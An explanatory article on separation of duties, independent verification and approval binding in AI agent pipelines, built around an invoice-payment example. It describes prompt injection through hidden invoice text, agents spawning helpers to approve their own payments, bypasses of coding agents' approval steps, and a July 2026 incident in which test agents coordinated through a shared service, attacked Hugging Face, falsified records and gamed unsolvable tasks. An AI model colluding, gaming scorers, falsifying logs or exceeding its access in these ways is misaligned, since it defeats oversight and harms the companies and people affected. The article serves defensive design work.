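# Separation of duties and independent verification in AI agent pipelines

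## What separation of duties and independent verification mean

Separation of duties means splitting a sensitive task among several parties so that none can complete it alone. Accountants and banks developed it to deter fraud and catch mistakes. Independent verification means having someone other than the maker of a piece of work judge whether it is right. Aerospace and defence engineers developed it to find software faults before lives depended on the software. Companies now let AI agents (language models that choose and take actions, such as sending an email or making a payment) do consequential work. Designers of these systems have borrowed both ideas by having one component propose an action and others check, release and record it.

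### Dividing a task among people

Accounting traditionally gives different people the jobs of authorising a transaction, carrying it out, holding the asset and recording what happened. Another person usually handles reconciliation, which means comparing the records with the asset itself. If one clerk combines two of these jobs by both opening the post and approving write-offs, the clerk can pocket a customer's cheque and cancel the debt as uncollectable, and the books will still balance. If a colleague approves write-offs, the clerk can still steal the cheque, but the debt stays on the books until someone asks the customer about it.

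Banks apply separation of duties to single transactions under the name maker-checker, or the four-eyes principle. One employee enters a payment, and the bank's software doesn't send the money until a different employee confirms it. A bank can apply the rule to each transaction instead of to job titles, so that an employee can enter payments and confirm her colleagues' payments but can't confirm her own. Security researchers call this dynamic separation of duty.

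In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder applied the principle to computing in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. One of their eight design principles for protection mechanisms is separation of privilege, which they credit to Roger Needham. A mechanism that needs two keys is more robust than one that needs only one, because different programs, organisations or people can each hold a key. Once the keys are held separately, they write, "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust is sufficient" to compromise what the lock protects. Their examples are a bank's safe-deposit box and a nuclear weapon that fires only when two people both give the correct command.

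Some of Saltzer and Schroeder's other principles also apply to any checkpoint between a request and its execution. Complete mediation means that every access to every object has to pass the check. Requiring two keys does little good if another route bypasses them. Least privilege means that each program and user has only the powers the job requires, which limits the damage from an accident. Fail-safe defaults means that the system refuses access unless it has a reason to permit it. Saltzer and Schroeder argue that a bug in a mechanism that grants permission tends to lock out legitimate users, who complain, while a bug in one that lists exclusions tends to let people in, which may go unnoticed in normal use.

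In 1987, when computer security focused heavily on military secrecy, David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney argued that commercial systems have a different central need, integrity, meaning that neither error nor fraud corrupts the data. In the Clark-Wilson model, users can change protected data only through certified programs, each of which takes the data from one valid state to another. For example, a program might debit one account and credit another by the same sum. The system keeps a list of which users may run which programs on which data, and that list must respect separation of duty. Whoever certifies a program may not also run it. Every program logs enough for someone to reconstruct what it did. A program that accepts outside input must either convert it into valid data or reject it, whatever value the input takes.

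The paper prompted a workshop that October, whose proceedings are in NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems*. Nash and Poland, of the British firm Gamma Secure Systems, disagreed with the paper, citing a widely used commercial product for protecting financial transactions. The product enforced a sensible, well-defined policy that included separation of duty, but it did not satisfy the Clark-Wilson rules. The model is therefore better read as one careful way of achieving integrity than as a test that every sound system passes.

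Separation of duties has since become a routine item in security catalogues. The American catalogue, NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-53, 2020), includes it as control AC-5. Under the wording reproduced in Open Security Architecture's *AC-05 Separation of Duties*, an organisation must identify and document the duties that need separating and define access authorisations that support the separation. The accompanying guidance adds that the staff who administer access control should not also administer audit, since somebody with both powers could grant himself access and then remove the trace. A fuller copy of the guidance, in Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 AC-5*, warns that violations can span several systems, so an organisation has to consider them together. An employee's rights in the purchasing system and her rights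 in the payment system may each look harmless until someone compares them. NIST says only that the control "helps to reduce the risk of malevolent activity without collusion", which leaves open what happens when two people conspire.

### Independent verification in engineering

Honest people also miss their own mistakes. *Software Independent Verification and Validation*, a chapter of NASA's software engineering handbook, justifies independent review on the grounds that developers may have conflicts of interest or unintentional biases when they assess their own work. Engineers call the practice independent verification and validation, or IV&V. Verification checks whether the product conforms to its requirements, and validation checks whether it solves the right problem for its users. A program may pass verification but fail validation if it meets a requirement that was mistaken from the start.

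NASA's *Independent Verification and Validation Technical Framework* (2023) has its analysts ask whether a system's software will do what it is supposed to do, whether it will refrain from doing what it is not supposed to do, and whether it will respond as expected under adverse conditions. Ordinary testing tends to concentrate on the first question, although an attacker is more interested in the other two.

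Independence has a definite meaning here. In an annex to the 2004 edition of its standard 1012, IEEE (2005), the engineers' professional body, defines it by three parameters. (The current edition is the one that IEEE (2025) published.)

Technical independence requires reviewers who took no part in the development, form their own understanding of the problem, and use their own test tools. Where a separate tool would cost too much, as with a compiler, they share the developers' tool but first test it for faults that could mask errors in the software under review. Managerial independence requires a separate organisation to run the review, choose what to examine and how, and report its findings without asking the developers for permission. Financial independence requires an outside organisation to control the budget, so that nobody can weaken the review by diverting its funds.

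Few reviews have all three in full. IEEE grades five common arrangements:

| Form of IV&V | Technical | Managerial | Financial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical (a separate organisation) | rigorous | rigorous | rigorous |
| Modified (reports to the main contractor) | rigorous | conditional | rigorous |
| Integrated (works alongside the developers) | conditional | rigorous | rigorous |
| Internal (the developer's own staff) | conditional | conditional | conditional |
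| Embedded (inside the development process) | minimal | minimal | minimal |

The grades are open to argument. In National Academies Press' *Independent Verification and Validation of Critical Software*, a committee that examined the Space Shuttle's software in the early 1990s took a less favourable view of the modified form, because its reviewers take both direction and funding from the organisation that directs the developers. The committee also gives examples from practice. The US Navy had one of its laboratories write software for the Trident submarine programme and another verify it, which is the classical form. The safety office at NASA's Johnson Space Center had managerial independence, because it reported to the centre's director and not to the Shuttle programme, but it lacked financial independence, because part of its funding for this work came from that programme.

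The committee reports that, in the Air Force's experience, findings took longer to reach developers the farther the reviewers were from daily development. But internal reviewers can overlook an error because they share the assumptions that hid it from their colleagues. The same concern applies when one language model reviews another's work.

### An agent pipeline that pays invoices

An agent pipeline is a chain of software components that together carry out a task. At least one of the components is a language model that chooses actions. For example, suppose a company automates payments to its suppliers. An agent, called the maker, reads each incoming invoice, finds the matching purchase order, and proposes how much to pay and to which bank account. A verifier then compares the proposal with a specification, the company's statement of what counts as correct or permitted. Here, the supplier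 must be on the approved list, the account must be the one on file, the sum must match the order, the goods must have arrived, and the invoice must not have been paid already. The verifier may be ordinary code, a person, or an LLM judge, which is a language model that gives a verdict.

A gate outside the model allows the proposal, refuses it or escalates it to a human. An executor holds the bank credentials and makes the payments that the gate has allowed, so a verdict cannot move money by itself. A log keeps the record, which an auditor examines afterwards. In accounting terms, the gate authorises, the executor both carries out the transaction and has access to the asset, the log records, and the auditor reconciles. A principal is any party, human or software, that receives authority in its own name. Saltzer and Schroeder call the principal the unit of accountability in a computer system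 because the system attributes actions to it.

The maker in this pipeline is a language model, which receives its instructions and the documents it works on as one stream of text and cannot reliably keep them apart. This leaves it open to prompt injection, which is text in a document that the model follows as if it were an instruction from its user. A human clerk does not have this weakness in the same form. For example, a dishonest supplier might add a line in tiny white type at the foot of an invoice, stating that the bank details have changed and that the finance director has already approved the payment. A clerk would not see the line, and would probably phone to check if she did. The agent may simply propose a payment to the new account. The line can also mislead an LLM judge that reads the same invoice.

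The Clark-Wilson rule for outside input requires a program that takes untrusted input, such as an invoice, to behave validly on every possible input. Engineers can sometimes establish this for a short piece of conventional code, but nobody can currently establish it for a language model reading free text.

Separation of duties limits what one party can do. In this pipeline, a maker without bank credentials can propose a fraudulent payment but cannot make one. Verification checks whether what the maker did is right. A pipeline can have either without the other. If the gate requires approval from a second component that approves whatever it receives, the duties are separate, but nobody has checked anything and the fraudulent invoice still goes through. If the maker holds the bank credentials itself and an excellent reviewer comments before each payment, the checking is good, but the maker can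 disregard the comments and pay anyway.

The older practices have the same gap. An organisation can satisfy the wording of AC-5 with approvers who never read what they approve. NASA's IV&V teams recommend whether a project should move to its next stage, but the project's managers make the decision. This arrangement is reasonable among engineers who are accountable for their decisions, but it is much weaker when a model can disregard the advice after reading an invoice containing malicious instructions.

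### Two ways for a verifier to be wrong

A verifier can pass a payment that it should have refused, or refuse one that it should have passed. Two rates describe these errors:

- false acceptance rate = wrong or forbidden proposals passed ÷ all wrong or forbidden proposals
- false rejection rate = correct and permitted proposals refused ÷ all correct and permitted proposals

The false acceptance rate is a share of the wrong proposals, and the false rejection rate is a share of the correct ones. When few proposals are wrong, even a low false rejection rate can mean that most refusals are mistakes. In a hypothetical month, 20 of 1,000 proposed payments are wrong. The verifier passes 3 of the 20 wrong ones, a false acceptance rate of 15%, and refuses 49 of the 980 correct ones, a false rejection rate of 5%. The company pays 934 invoices, and 3 of those payments, or about 0.3%, are wrong, compared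 with 2% without a verifier. But 49 of the 66 refused proposals, about three in four, were correct. A person who reviews the refusals will mostly find false alarms and may start approving refused payments without checking them.

A single accuracy figure would hide both error rates. The verifier in the example is right 94.8% of the time. One that approved everything would be right 98% of the time, because 980 of the 1,000 proposals were correct, but it would stop no bad payments. Each error rate also means little without the other. A verifier that refused everything would have a false acceptance rate of zero, but it would also block every correct payment.

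False rejections also tend to surface within weeks, because a supplier who has not been paid will call. A false acceptance may stay in the ledger until an auditor finds it, if one does. Saltzer and Schroeder make nearly the same point about permissions and exclusions.

Both rates are measured against the specification. If an employee creates a purchase order for goods the company never needed, an invoice that matches the order satisfies every rule above, so the verifier will pass it, and this won't count as an error. Engineers call this a failure of validation, and a better verifier would not fix it.

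### What the old controls take for granted

Maker-checker and similar controls rely on facts about people that nobody needed to write into the rules. One is that two employees have separate memories and separate reasons for doubt. But two AI agents may be the same model run twice with different instructions. If both also act through one service account, the system cannot tell them apart, and they are a single principal for accountability purposes.

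Human approvers can also be personally liable. An employee deciding whether to approve a payment knows she could lose her job or go to prison for approving a fraudulent one. An AI agent faces neither penalty, so the liability stays with people and firms, possibly with someone who never saw the payment.

Conspiring is also difficult for people. A dishonest clerk has to find a willing colleague, risk being reported, share the money and then trust the colleague to keep quiet for years. Agents don't face these obstacles in the same form. Two agents may not need an agreement, since a single hidden line in an invoice they both read can push both towards the same wrong answer.

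A designer can rebuild some of this. Separate accounts and credentials make two components distinct principals, and the gate can check that the principal approving a payment is not the one that proposed it. But separate credentials do not make two copies of a model reason differently, and no software setting makes them fear dismissal, so the company still has to name a person who is accountable for what the gate lets through.

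## Dividing authority so that no agent can finish alone

Separate accounts make the maker and the verifier distinct principals, but they do not guarantee that a payment needs both, because the maker may have another way to reach the bank. To check whether a company has divided authority, someone has to work out which parties, alone or together, could make a payment, regardless of their job titles.

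### Who has to take part

*AuthorityLens* (Chen, Jing and colleagues, 2026) turns that exercise into a measurement. It defines an outcome as a completed change to something that needs protection, such as money arriving in a supplier's account. Requesting and approving a payment are steps towards that outcome, not outcomes themselves. A group of principals is sufficient for an outcome if it can bring the outcome about without help. It is a minimal sufficient coalition if removing any member would leave it unable to do so. One outcome can have several of these coalitions, and the size of the smallest is the minimum number of parties an attacker has to control or fool.

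Take three versions of the invoice pipeline:

| Version | How money can leave the account | Minimal sufficient coalition | Parties needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | The maker holds the bank credentials | {maker} | 1 |
| Approval | The maker proposes, and the gate releases the payment only if the verifier approves | {maker, verifier} | 2 |
| Approval with a side door | As above, but the maker can also edit the file of released payments that the executor reads each night | {maker} | 1 |

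The two approval versions would look the same on an organisation chart. With the side door open, the maker and the verifier can still pay a supplier by the official route, but they are no longer a minimal coalition, because the maker can pay without the verifier. The gate and the executor belong to no coalition, because they are fixed code that applies the system's rules. An administrator who can rewrite the gate is a coalition of one, because she can arrange any payment.

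An agent can be part of a coalition without intending harm. If a forged delivery note fools a verifier into approving a fraudulent invoice, the verifier has contributed to the payment as much as if it had taken part on purpose.

Chen and colleagues apply these definitions to a fixed list of N outcomes, which they call a portfolio. For each system, under given settings, they compute three numbers:

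- System Authority = |A| ÷ N, where A is the set of outcomes that at least one coalition can bring about.
- Authority Separation = Σ m(x) ÷ |A|, summed over the outcomes x in A, where m(x) is the size of the smallest coalition for x.
- Principal Authority of a principal p = Σ 1/d(p, x) ÷ N, summed over the whole portfolio, where d(p, x) is the size of the smallest minimal sufficient coalition that includes p. The term is zero if no such coalition includes p.

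Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has an Ask mode in which the assistant needs the user's approval for riskier actions. Of the 599 outcomes in the portfolio, the assistant can bring about 318 alone and another 279 together with the user. The other 2 are unachievable. System Authority is therefore 597/599, or 0.997. Authority Separation is (318 × 1 + 279 × 2)/597, or 1.467, so an achievable outcome needs about 1.5 parties on average. The assistant's Principal Authority is (318 + 279/2)/599 = 0.764, and the user's is (279/2)/599 = 0.233. These scores measure capacity, so they need not add up to one.

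The calculation uses the smallest coalition available in any state the settings allow. If a payment normally needs two parties but needs only one after an agent has started a helper, the payment counts as needing one.

### Thirteen configurations of three coding agents

Chen and colleagues measured 13 configurations of Codex, OpenCode (an open-source coding agent) and Gemini CLI (Google's coding agent for the command line). Their portfolio covers seven themes, including files, network operations, access rights and software delivery. They read the products' source code and ran experiments in simulated environments with invented data and credentials. They also supplied the approval decisions themselves, so the study shows which routes exist and not how often a user or a reviewing model would say yes. Nine of the configurations show the main patterns:

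| Configuration | Achievable outcomes (of 599) | Authority Separation | Main assistant's Principal Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, Ask (user approves) | 597 | 1.467 | 0.764 |
| Codex, Auto (a model approves) | 597 | 1.467 | 0.764 |
| Codex, Full Access | 599 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| OpenCode, Build | 537 | 1.000 | 0.896 |
| OpenCode, Plan | 537 | 1.000 | 0.896 |
| Gemini CLI, Default | 552 | 1.857 | 0.527 |
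| Gemini CLI, Default with Model Review | 552 | 2.837 | 0.338 |
| Gemini CLI, Yolo | 552 | 1.013 | 0.916 |
| Gemini CLI, Yolo with Model Review | 552 | 1.993 | 0.468 |

Codex's Full Access mode adds only two possible outcomes, but it removes the need for a second party. The share of outcomes that the assistant can bring about alone rises from 53% to 100%.

In OpenCode, all 537 outcomes available in Build mode remain available in Plan mode, each to a single agent. Plan mode is meant for planning, so it blocks the main agent's ordinary file-editing tool, but it leaves the agent its shell, a command line from which it can run other programs that edit files. The agent can also delegate to helpers that have a shell. Gemini CLI's Plan mode removes the shell, and the number of achievable outcomes falls from 552 to 76.

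Gemini's Model Review adds a reviewing model as a required party on nearly every route to an outcome, without closing any route. In Yolo mode, which prompts the user about only seven outcomes, turning on Model Review raises Authority Separation from 1.013 to 1.993. Eleven outcomes still need only one party because they finish before the review begins.

The model that approves requests in Codex's Auto mode can bring about 134 outcomes by itself, in addition to the 279 it shares with the assistant. An attacker who took over that reviewer would gain a capable agent as well as a source of approvals. A reviewer in a payment pipeline should only be able to give or withhold approval.

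How well approval rules work also depends on what else restricts the agent. Chen and colleagues found ways to get commands past the review step in both Codex and OpenCode. In Codex, this let the agent delete files inside its own workspace without approval. It still needed approval to delete files outside the workspace, because Codex runs commands in a sandbox, an enclosed environment that limits what programs can touch. OpenCode has no sandbox, so its agent could delete outside files without approval. The researchers reported the findings to both developers on 25 September 2026, but they caution that a report does not mean the developers have confirmed the problem.

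The figures probably overstate how well the products divide authority. If the researchers missed a route, the system can do more than they found, or needs fewer parties to do it, so each count of required parties is an upper limit. The study also gives every outcome the same weight, though some would do far more damage than others, and it counts a reviewer as a full separate party even if that reviewer is inattentive or not independent.

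### Copying authority instead of dividing it

Adding an agent can divide authority or merely copy it. Chen and colleagues call it authority separation if the existing agent now needs the new agent's participation, and authority replication if the new agent can bring about the same outcomes by itself. Separation lowers the original agent's score. Gemini's assistant in Yolo mode drops from 0.916 to 0.468 once it needs the reviewer. Replication does not change the score. Every eligible assistant that Codex spawns in Ask mode scores 0.764, the same as its parent, however many there are. OpenCode's Explore agent, which explores a codebase, scores 0.896, as much as the main agent. Gemini's Investigator, which copies only the ability to read, scores 0.115.

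If a company gives five more invoice agents the same bank credentials as its first, any of the six can make a payment alone, and an attacker has to fool only one of them.

Giving each helper agent fewer rights limits the damage an attacker can do by taking one over. Dantuluri and Sundi (2026) simulated such a takeover in *Delegation Without Trust*. The helper could reach all 8,100 actions in the simulation when the parent agent passed on its whole credential, but an average of only 1.5 across 2,000 random scenarios when the parent passed on just what the delegated task needed. Dantuluri and Sundi work for VotalAI, which sells a product built on this design, and they compare it with about the worst alternative available, so the size of the gap is weak evidence of what a typical company would gain. Narrowing a helper's rights also doesn't divide authority, because a helper that can still pay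 an invoice can pay it alone.

### Agents that approve their own requests

A pipeline that requires a second party can lose that safeguard when its agents can direct one another. According to an industry analysis quoted in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026), separation of duties works because people cannot approve their own requests, but "[a]gents can, by routing through each other."

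Suppose the gate checks only that the proposing account differs from the approving account. The maker proposes a payment, then starts a helper under a new account and instructs it to approve, saying that the finance team has already checked the invoice. The helper approves, and the gate finds two different accounts and releases the money. The log lists two parties, but the maker wrote both the proposal and the reason for approving it, so the minimal sufficient coalition is {maker}. Two existing agents can reach a similar result by approving each other's proposals, which a rule that only bars self-approval doesn't prevent.

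The gate therefore has to check more than whether the proposer and approver have different names. If the proposer can create the approver, choose it from a pool or write its instructions, the approver adds little protection. Jing's design separates planning, approval, execution and audit for a single agent, and he puts collusion among several agents outside its scope.

Spawning also makes the older distinction between static and dynamic separation harder to apply. Static separation fixes roles in advance, so an account that can propose payments can never be given the right to approve them. Dynamic separation, as in a bank's maker-checker rule, only prevents an account from approving a payment that it proposed itself. Chen and colleagues credit Sandhu (1988) and Simon and Zurko (1997) with showing that separation can depend on a task's history as well as on standing permissions.

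An administrator's static list has no entry for an agent that the maker creates after the list is written. Dynamic separation checks who has already handled a payment, and the new agent hasn't, so it passes. Both kinds of rule need a record of who created whom, so that the gate can treat an agent and all its descendants as one party to a given payment.

Eisenach, George and colleagues (2026), in *L3M*, build part of this division of authority into a runtime, the software that starts agents and carries out their requests. They wrote it at Amazon in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check proofs about the code. A child agent's rights cannot exceed those of the agent that created it, and no agent can grant itself rights. Their wider design rule is that whoever writes an effect may not also authorise it, so an agent can edit a build script but only a human can clear it to run.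 Risky calls go to a second model that has no tools.

Under the inheritance rule, a maker that has no right to approve payments cannot pass that right to a helper it creates, or to any later descendant. But the rule only limits children to rights their parent holds. A parent with the rights to both make and approve payments could give one right to each of two children, instruct both, and get its payment through. Whoever sets up the system has to leave one of these rights out of the first agent's grant.

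Eisenach and colleagues also list the proof's limits. It covers only the rights a child receives at creation, and a human can add more later. A later grant has to stay within the rights of whoever issues it, but not within those of every ancestor. The guarantee that agents can't forge the tokens that carry their rights isn't proven and depends on how the developers build the software.

### Will the separated parties act together?

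Counting the parties an outcome needs is useful only if those parties are unlikely to go wrong together. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) state this condition explicitly in *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?*, using the example of a $100 expense claim that nobody has approved. They define an authority cut, κ, as the size of the smallest group whose signatures would satisfy the approval rule. If one signature is enough, κ = 1, and if the rule needs any two of three named signers, κ = 2. An attacker who controls fewer signers than κ cannot produce a valid approval for the false claim.

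This holds only if each signer controls its own credential, nobody can share or forge credentials, and honest signers do not endorse unsupported false claims. The last condition is hard for a language model to meet. An honest model may sign a persuasive forgery, and the attacker then has a second signature without having taken over a second signer.

In one experiment, Zhu and colleagues presented false claims to Claude Sonnet 5 and recorded how often it chose the action that the claim was supposed to justify. It never did so when the attacker controlled fewer signers than the rule required. When the attacker controlled every required signer, the model chose the action in 40% of cases under a one-signer rule (uncertainty range 23% to 57%) and 33% under a two-signer rule (17% to 50%). These ranges overlap so much that the two rates are hard to tell apart. Requiring a second signer made the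 attack harder to mount, but the results don't clearly show that it made the model more careful once the attacker controlled both.

An endorsement can also make a model more willing to act without giving it better information. In another experiment, with 24 tasks, adding an authenticated delegation of authority to a false claim made Claude choose the protected action 33 to 42 percentage points more often. The increase for true claims was similar. The visible text was identical for true and false claims, so Claude could not tell them apart, and the study measures only how much it relied on the endorsement. In a later experiment, a verified identity alone did not produce a consistent increase. Still, if one agent in a chain approves something carelessly, later agents may treat that approval as a reason to act.

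### What collusion costs people

Economists have studied the same problem with human supervisors. Jean Tirole's 1986 paper *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* models an owner, a worker and a supervisor. Output depends on the worker's effort and on conditions that the owner cannot see. When conditions are good, the worker can hit the target with little effort and keep the benefit. The supervisor sometimes obtains proof that conditions were good, which he can hide but cannot invent. The worker gains if the proof stays hidden, so he has a reason to share some of that gain with the supervisor.

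The owner's remedy is to pay the supervisor a reward for handing over the proof that is at least as large as the bribe the worker could offer. If hiding the proof is worth $1,000 to the worker, and he can pass all of it on, the reward must be at least $1,000. Later versions of the model assume that part of a bribe is lost because side payments are risky and awkward to arrange. If 40% is lost, a reward of $600 is enough. The owner can also reduce what the worker stands to gain, usually by giving him weaker incentives. Both remedies add to the cost of supervision beyond the supervisor's wage.

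Many ordinary controls work by making collusion harder. With staff rotation, for example, a clerk cannot count on dealing with the same approver next month. These controls depend on the parties having separate interests and needing something in return for helping each other.

Agents may help each other without needing anything in return. Two copies of a model have had the same training, so they tend to respond to a situation in the same way and make the same mistakes. If that training has left the model inclined to help other agents, both copies will be inclined to do so. And if one hidden line in an invoice misleads both the maker and the verifier, a minimal sufficient coalition of two protects the company little better than a coalition of one. Neither case requires the kind of side agreement Tirole describes, so the difficulty of making one is little or no obstacle.

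### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026 OpenAI ran cybersecurity tests on tens of thousands of agents and gave each one its own sandbox to keep them isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them began messaging each other through an internal service that supplied software packages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. These counts come from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and one from the safety organisation Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI preparing it. OpenAI also published a technical report in August.

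Nobody had organised the agents into a team. Many had tasks that could not be solved as intended, and they looked for other ways to get a passing score. According to OpenAI, the test's 898 tasks include 198 that no model has ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other. More than 50 agents joined within a few hours of the first message on the main board. They sent over 70,000 messages and files in less than a week.

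A common interest explains part of this, since a general way of fooling the automated scorer would have helped all the agents. It does not explain why some agents risked their own tasks on experiments so that others could learn from the results. Some agents recruited volunteers, looking for those with little of their budget left. A worker in Tirole's model would have wanted payment for such help. METR found that agents joined the attack even though they recognised that it was unethical and outside their tasks. They expected the group's research to be useful, and they were generally inclined to help other agents. Of 533 agents already active on the board before the attack began, more than 90% took part.

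About 95% of the agents involved were copies of one internal research model, and nearly all the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model. METR noticed that agents often understood very terse messages immediately, and suggests this may be because they were the same or similar models working on similar tasks. They apparently had to explain much less to each other than human conspirators do.

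The agents also developed their own system of approvals. They claimed ownership of shared resources, asked others to hold off, and recognised vetoes. Some signed their messages cryptographically after cases of mistaken identity. These habits sometimes prevented accidents, but nobody outside the group had authorised any of them to approve anything. One agent announced a high-stakes step, allowed about 40 seconds for objections, received none and went ahead. Another acted on a signed message without checking the signature. These signatures could show that two messages had the same author, but not that the author was entitled to give permission.

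These approvals also influenced a model that METR used to study the incident. One agent had used stolen credentials to submit a change to a private code repository under a harmless-sounding description. METR asked a copy of GPT-5.6 Sol to review an earlier analysis of this episode, and it replied that the analysis might have overstated the problem because the agent had obtained approval from the other agents on the board. An LLM judge that accepted permission from fellow participants in this way would defeat any rule requiring a second approver.

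OpenAI attributes the behaviour partly to training. It trains its models to divide work among helper agents through an official collaboration tool, and believes they generalised from this to improvised channels. In one of the research model's training runs, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant, but the rate of more serious cases, such as sharing data the agents should not have shared, rose sharply.

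One warning came in late May, when an internal team saw agents exchanging messages. Another came in late June, when an alert led staff to the same kind of activity, and they decided there was no need to stop the test. After an outage in early July, OpenAI replaced the compromised service, removed a credential that many workloads had shared, and restarted the tests. The leaders responsible for incident response still did not understand why the agents' messages mattered. By 8 July agents had found a different way to communicate through the new copy of the service.

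The agents also tried to falsify the records of their own actions, mainly to deceive the automated scorer. METR found signs of successful falsification in at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts it received, all of it apparently small-scale testing. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. The two accounts may refer to different logs, but the reports leave this unclear. The incident is at least a reason to keep the log where no executing agent can change it.

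This was a test of hacking ability with safeguards switched off, and none of the agents had the job of checking another's work, so it can't be used to estimate how often a maker and a verifier in a payment system would collude. METR also worked within dates that OpenAI had set, and it relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, although copies of that model had taken part in the attack. The incident does show that separate sandboxes are not enough to stop agents from acting together, and that large numbers of them can begin to do so without anyone planning it. METR adds that incidents at other companies have also involved improvised message boards.

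### Making joint action harder

The most direct response is to remove the channels. OpenAI says it is isolating or replacing services that several workloads can reach, restricting outside connections, and placing separate network controls around each sandbox and the wider cluster. This makes coordination harder, but July's events show how difficult it is to remove them all. Any place where one agent can write and another can read may serve as a channel, and a working pipeline needs some of these so that the verifier can receive the maker's proposal. A designer can limit that connection to a few fixed fields, such as a supplier number, an amount and an order number, which leaves much less room for persuasion than a free-text explanation.

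OpenAI also calls for several independent controls over each risk, so that a group of agents would have to get around all of them at once. The benefit depends on the controls being independent. Two checks that run under one administrator account can fail together, and so can two LLM judges that use the same model and read the same document. It may help to use a different model for the verifier, or to give it evidence that the maker did not supply, but models with different names may still make the same mistakes.

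As a further layer, OpenAI is extending the automated monitoring of its agents' reasoning and actions, and plans to include unauthorised coordination between agents among the triggers for escalation. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after a monitor surfaces a problem. OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have caught the early activity and alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, but it made this judgement about its own system after it knew what to look for. The monitors are also models, and METR's experience with its reviewing model shows that they may adopt the point of view of the agents they review.

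Tirole's remedy of rewarding the supervisor for reporting does not work well for AI models, because they have no salary. The nearest equivalent is the reward a model receives during training, which its developer sets long before a company uses the model to check invoices. A developer could reward a verifier for every fault it finds, but a verifier trained that way might also learn to reject good invoices.

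A gate outside the models is more dependable because no message can change the rule it applies. Zhu and colleagues found that when approvals were invalid, two models, Nemotron and Llama, still requested the protected action in 52% and 54% of trials. The gate carried out none of these requests because it checked signatures with ordinary code. But it checked only the signatures, so it would accept a false claim that carried enough valid signatures.

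A designer can require that any group able to cause the most damaging outcomes include someone the agents cannot create, instruct or imitate. In the invoice pipeline, the gate might release money only to a bank account already on file, and any change to that file would require an employee to phone the supplier on a number from an earlier contract. An attacker who had fooled every model in the pipeline could still cause an overpayment to a genuine supplier, but would also have to fool the employee to send money to a new account.

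## Binding an approval to the exact action that runs

A company can require two parties to approve every payment and still lose money if the payment they approve is not the one that reaches the bank. After the approval, someone may change the account number, send the same payment twice, or reuse an old approval for a supplier that the company has since blocked. The gate can prevent this by tying each approval to one exact action, provided the executor checks that the approval is still valid for that action immediately before running it.

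### One payment from proposal to execution

Suppose a tool supplier sends an invoice for $4,200. A pipeline with this protection would handle it in five steps:

1. The maker submits a typed request, which is a record with fixed fields: the operation (pay an invoice), the invoice number, the supplier number, the bank account, the amount and the purchase order.
2. The gate compares the fields with its policy and looks at the verifier's verdict. It then allows the request, refuses it or asks a person.
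3. If the answer is yes, the gate issues an approval that contains a digest of the request, a serial number and an expiry time.
4. The executor computes the digest again from the payment it is about to send. If the digests match and the approval is neither used nor expired, the executor marks the approval as used and sends the payment.
5. The log, or ledger, gains an entry at each step, so an auditor can later match the bank's record to a request and an approval.

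A digest is a short fingerprint that a hash function such as SHA-256 computes from the exact bytes of a file or message. Changing one digit of the account number produces a different digest, and nobody knows a practical way to make two requests with the same digest. But the maker can compute digests too, so the gate has to sign its approvals or store them where the maker cannot write.

*Provable Authority* (2026), a protocol proposal, illustrates its design with two hypothetical payments. For a routine $3,800 invoice from an established supplier, the software that submits the payment rebuilds the digest, uses up the authorisation and records every stage through to reconciliation. The agent then proposes a $50,000 payment to a new supplier, which it may not make alone. This payment needs a manager's approval of the exact digest and, because it exceeds $25,000, a second approver. The approval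 covers only that payment, so the agent's limits don't change.

### Why fixed fields are easier to judge than free text

Many agents act by writing shell commands, and the same action can be written in many ways. On Windows, a command to delete a protected file can identify it by its full path, a path relative to the current folder, an abbreviated name left over from older versions of the system, or a path that uses a variable for the folder. The agent can also use Python to delete the file instead of the usual delete command. A gate that looks for forbidden text has to recognise every variant.

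In the system Jing built, a typed request names an operation from a closed list and gives absolute paths and typed arguments, so the gate can compare them with its rules without interpreting shell syntax. In the invoice pipeline, ordinary code can check whether 4,200 is below the limit and whether the account matches the one on file. If the maker instead wrote "settle what we owe the tool supplier, including the surcharge in their note", somebody would have to interpret the sentence. If a language model did that, it would have to read the supplier's note, which could contain a prompt injection.

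A request with fixed fields can still be wrong or harmful. When Jing tested a version that accepted only typed requests, 4 of the 18 applicable attacks still got through. A typed payment to a fraudster's account is well formed, so the gate can reject it only if its policy specifies which accounts are acceptable.

### A payment that changes after approval

Suppose the approval covers only a description. The maker writes "Pay the tool supplier's October invoice, $4,200" and saves the bank instruction in a separate file. The approver approves the description. A compromised agent replaces the account number in the file before the executor opens it. The executor finds a genuine approval, opens the file and pays the attacker, and the ledger shows a completed payment with a proper request and approval.

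Security engineers call this a time-of-check-to-time-of-use attack, because the attacker changes something between the check and the action. Jing's first implementation was vulnerable because it checked the digest of the stated intention but not of the file that would run. An agent could obtain approval, swap the file and execute the new one. In a live test with decoy files, two of seven swaps deleted the decoy. After Jing bound the approval to the file's bytes, none of the seven swapped files ran.

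The same attack works on a web page. *The Verifiable Action Card* (2026) describes a page whose script rewrites a hidden recipient field after the user clicks "Approve", so that a payment to Alice goes to a criminal's account. No check made before the click can catch this. The proposed remedy records the recipient and amount at approval, then compares them with the request about to leave the browser. If they differ, the software cancels the payment and asks the user again.

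European payment law already has a version of this rule for people, called dynamic linking. Under *Chapter II Security Measures for the Application of Strong Customer Authentication*, a customer's authentication code must be specific to the amount and payee the customer agreed to, and any change to either one invalidates the code. PYMNTS, a trade publication, reports that finance chiefs are adopting a similar rule for agents by binding each approval, outside the agent's control, to an exact amount, recipient and account.

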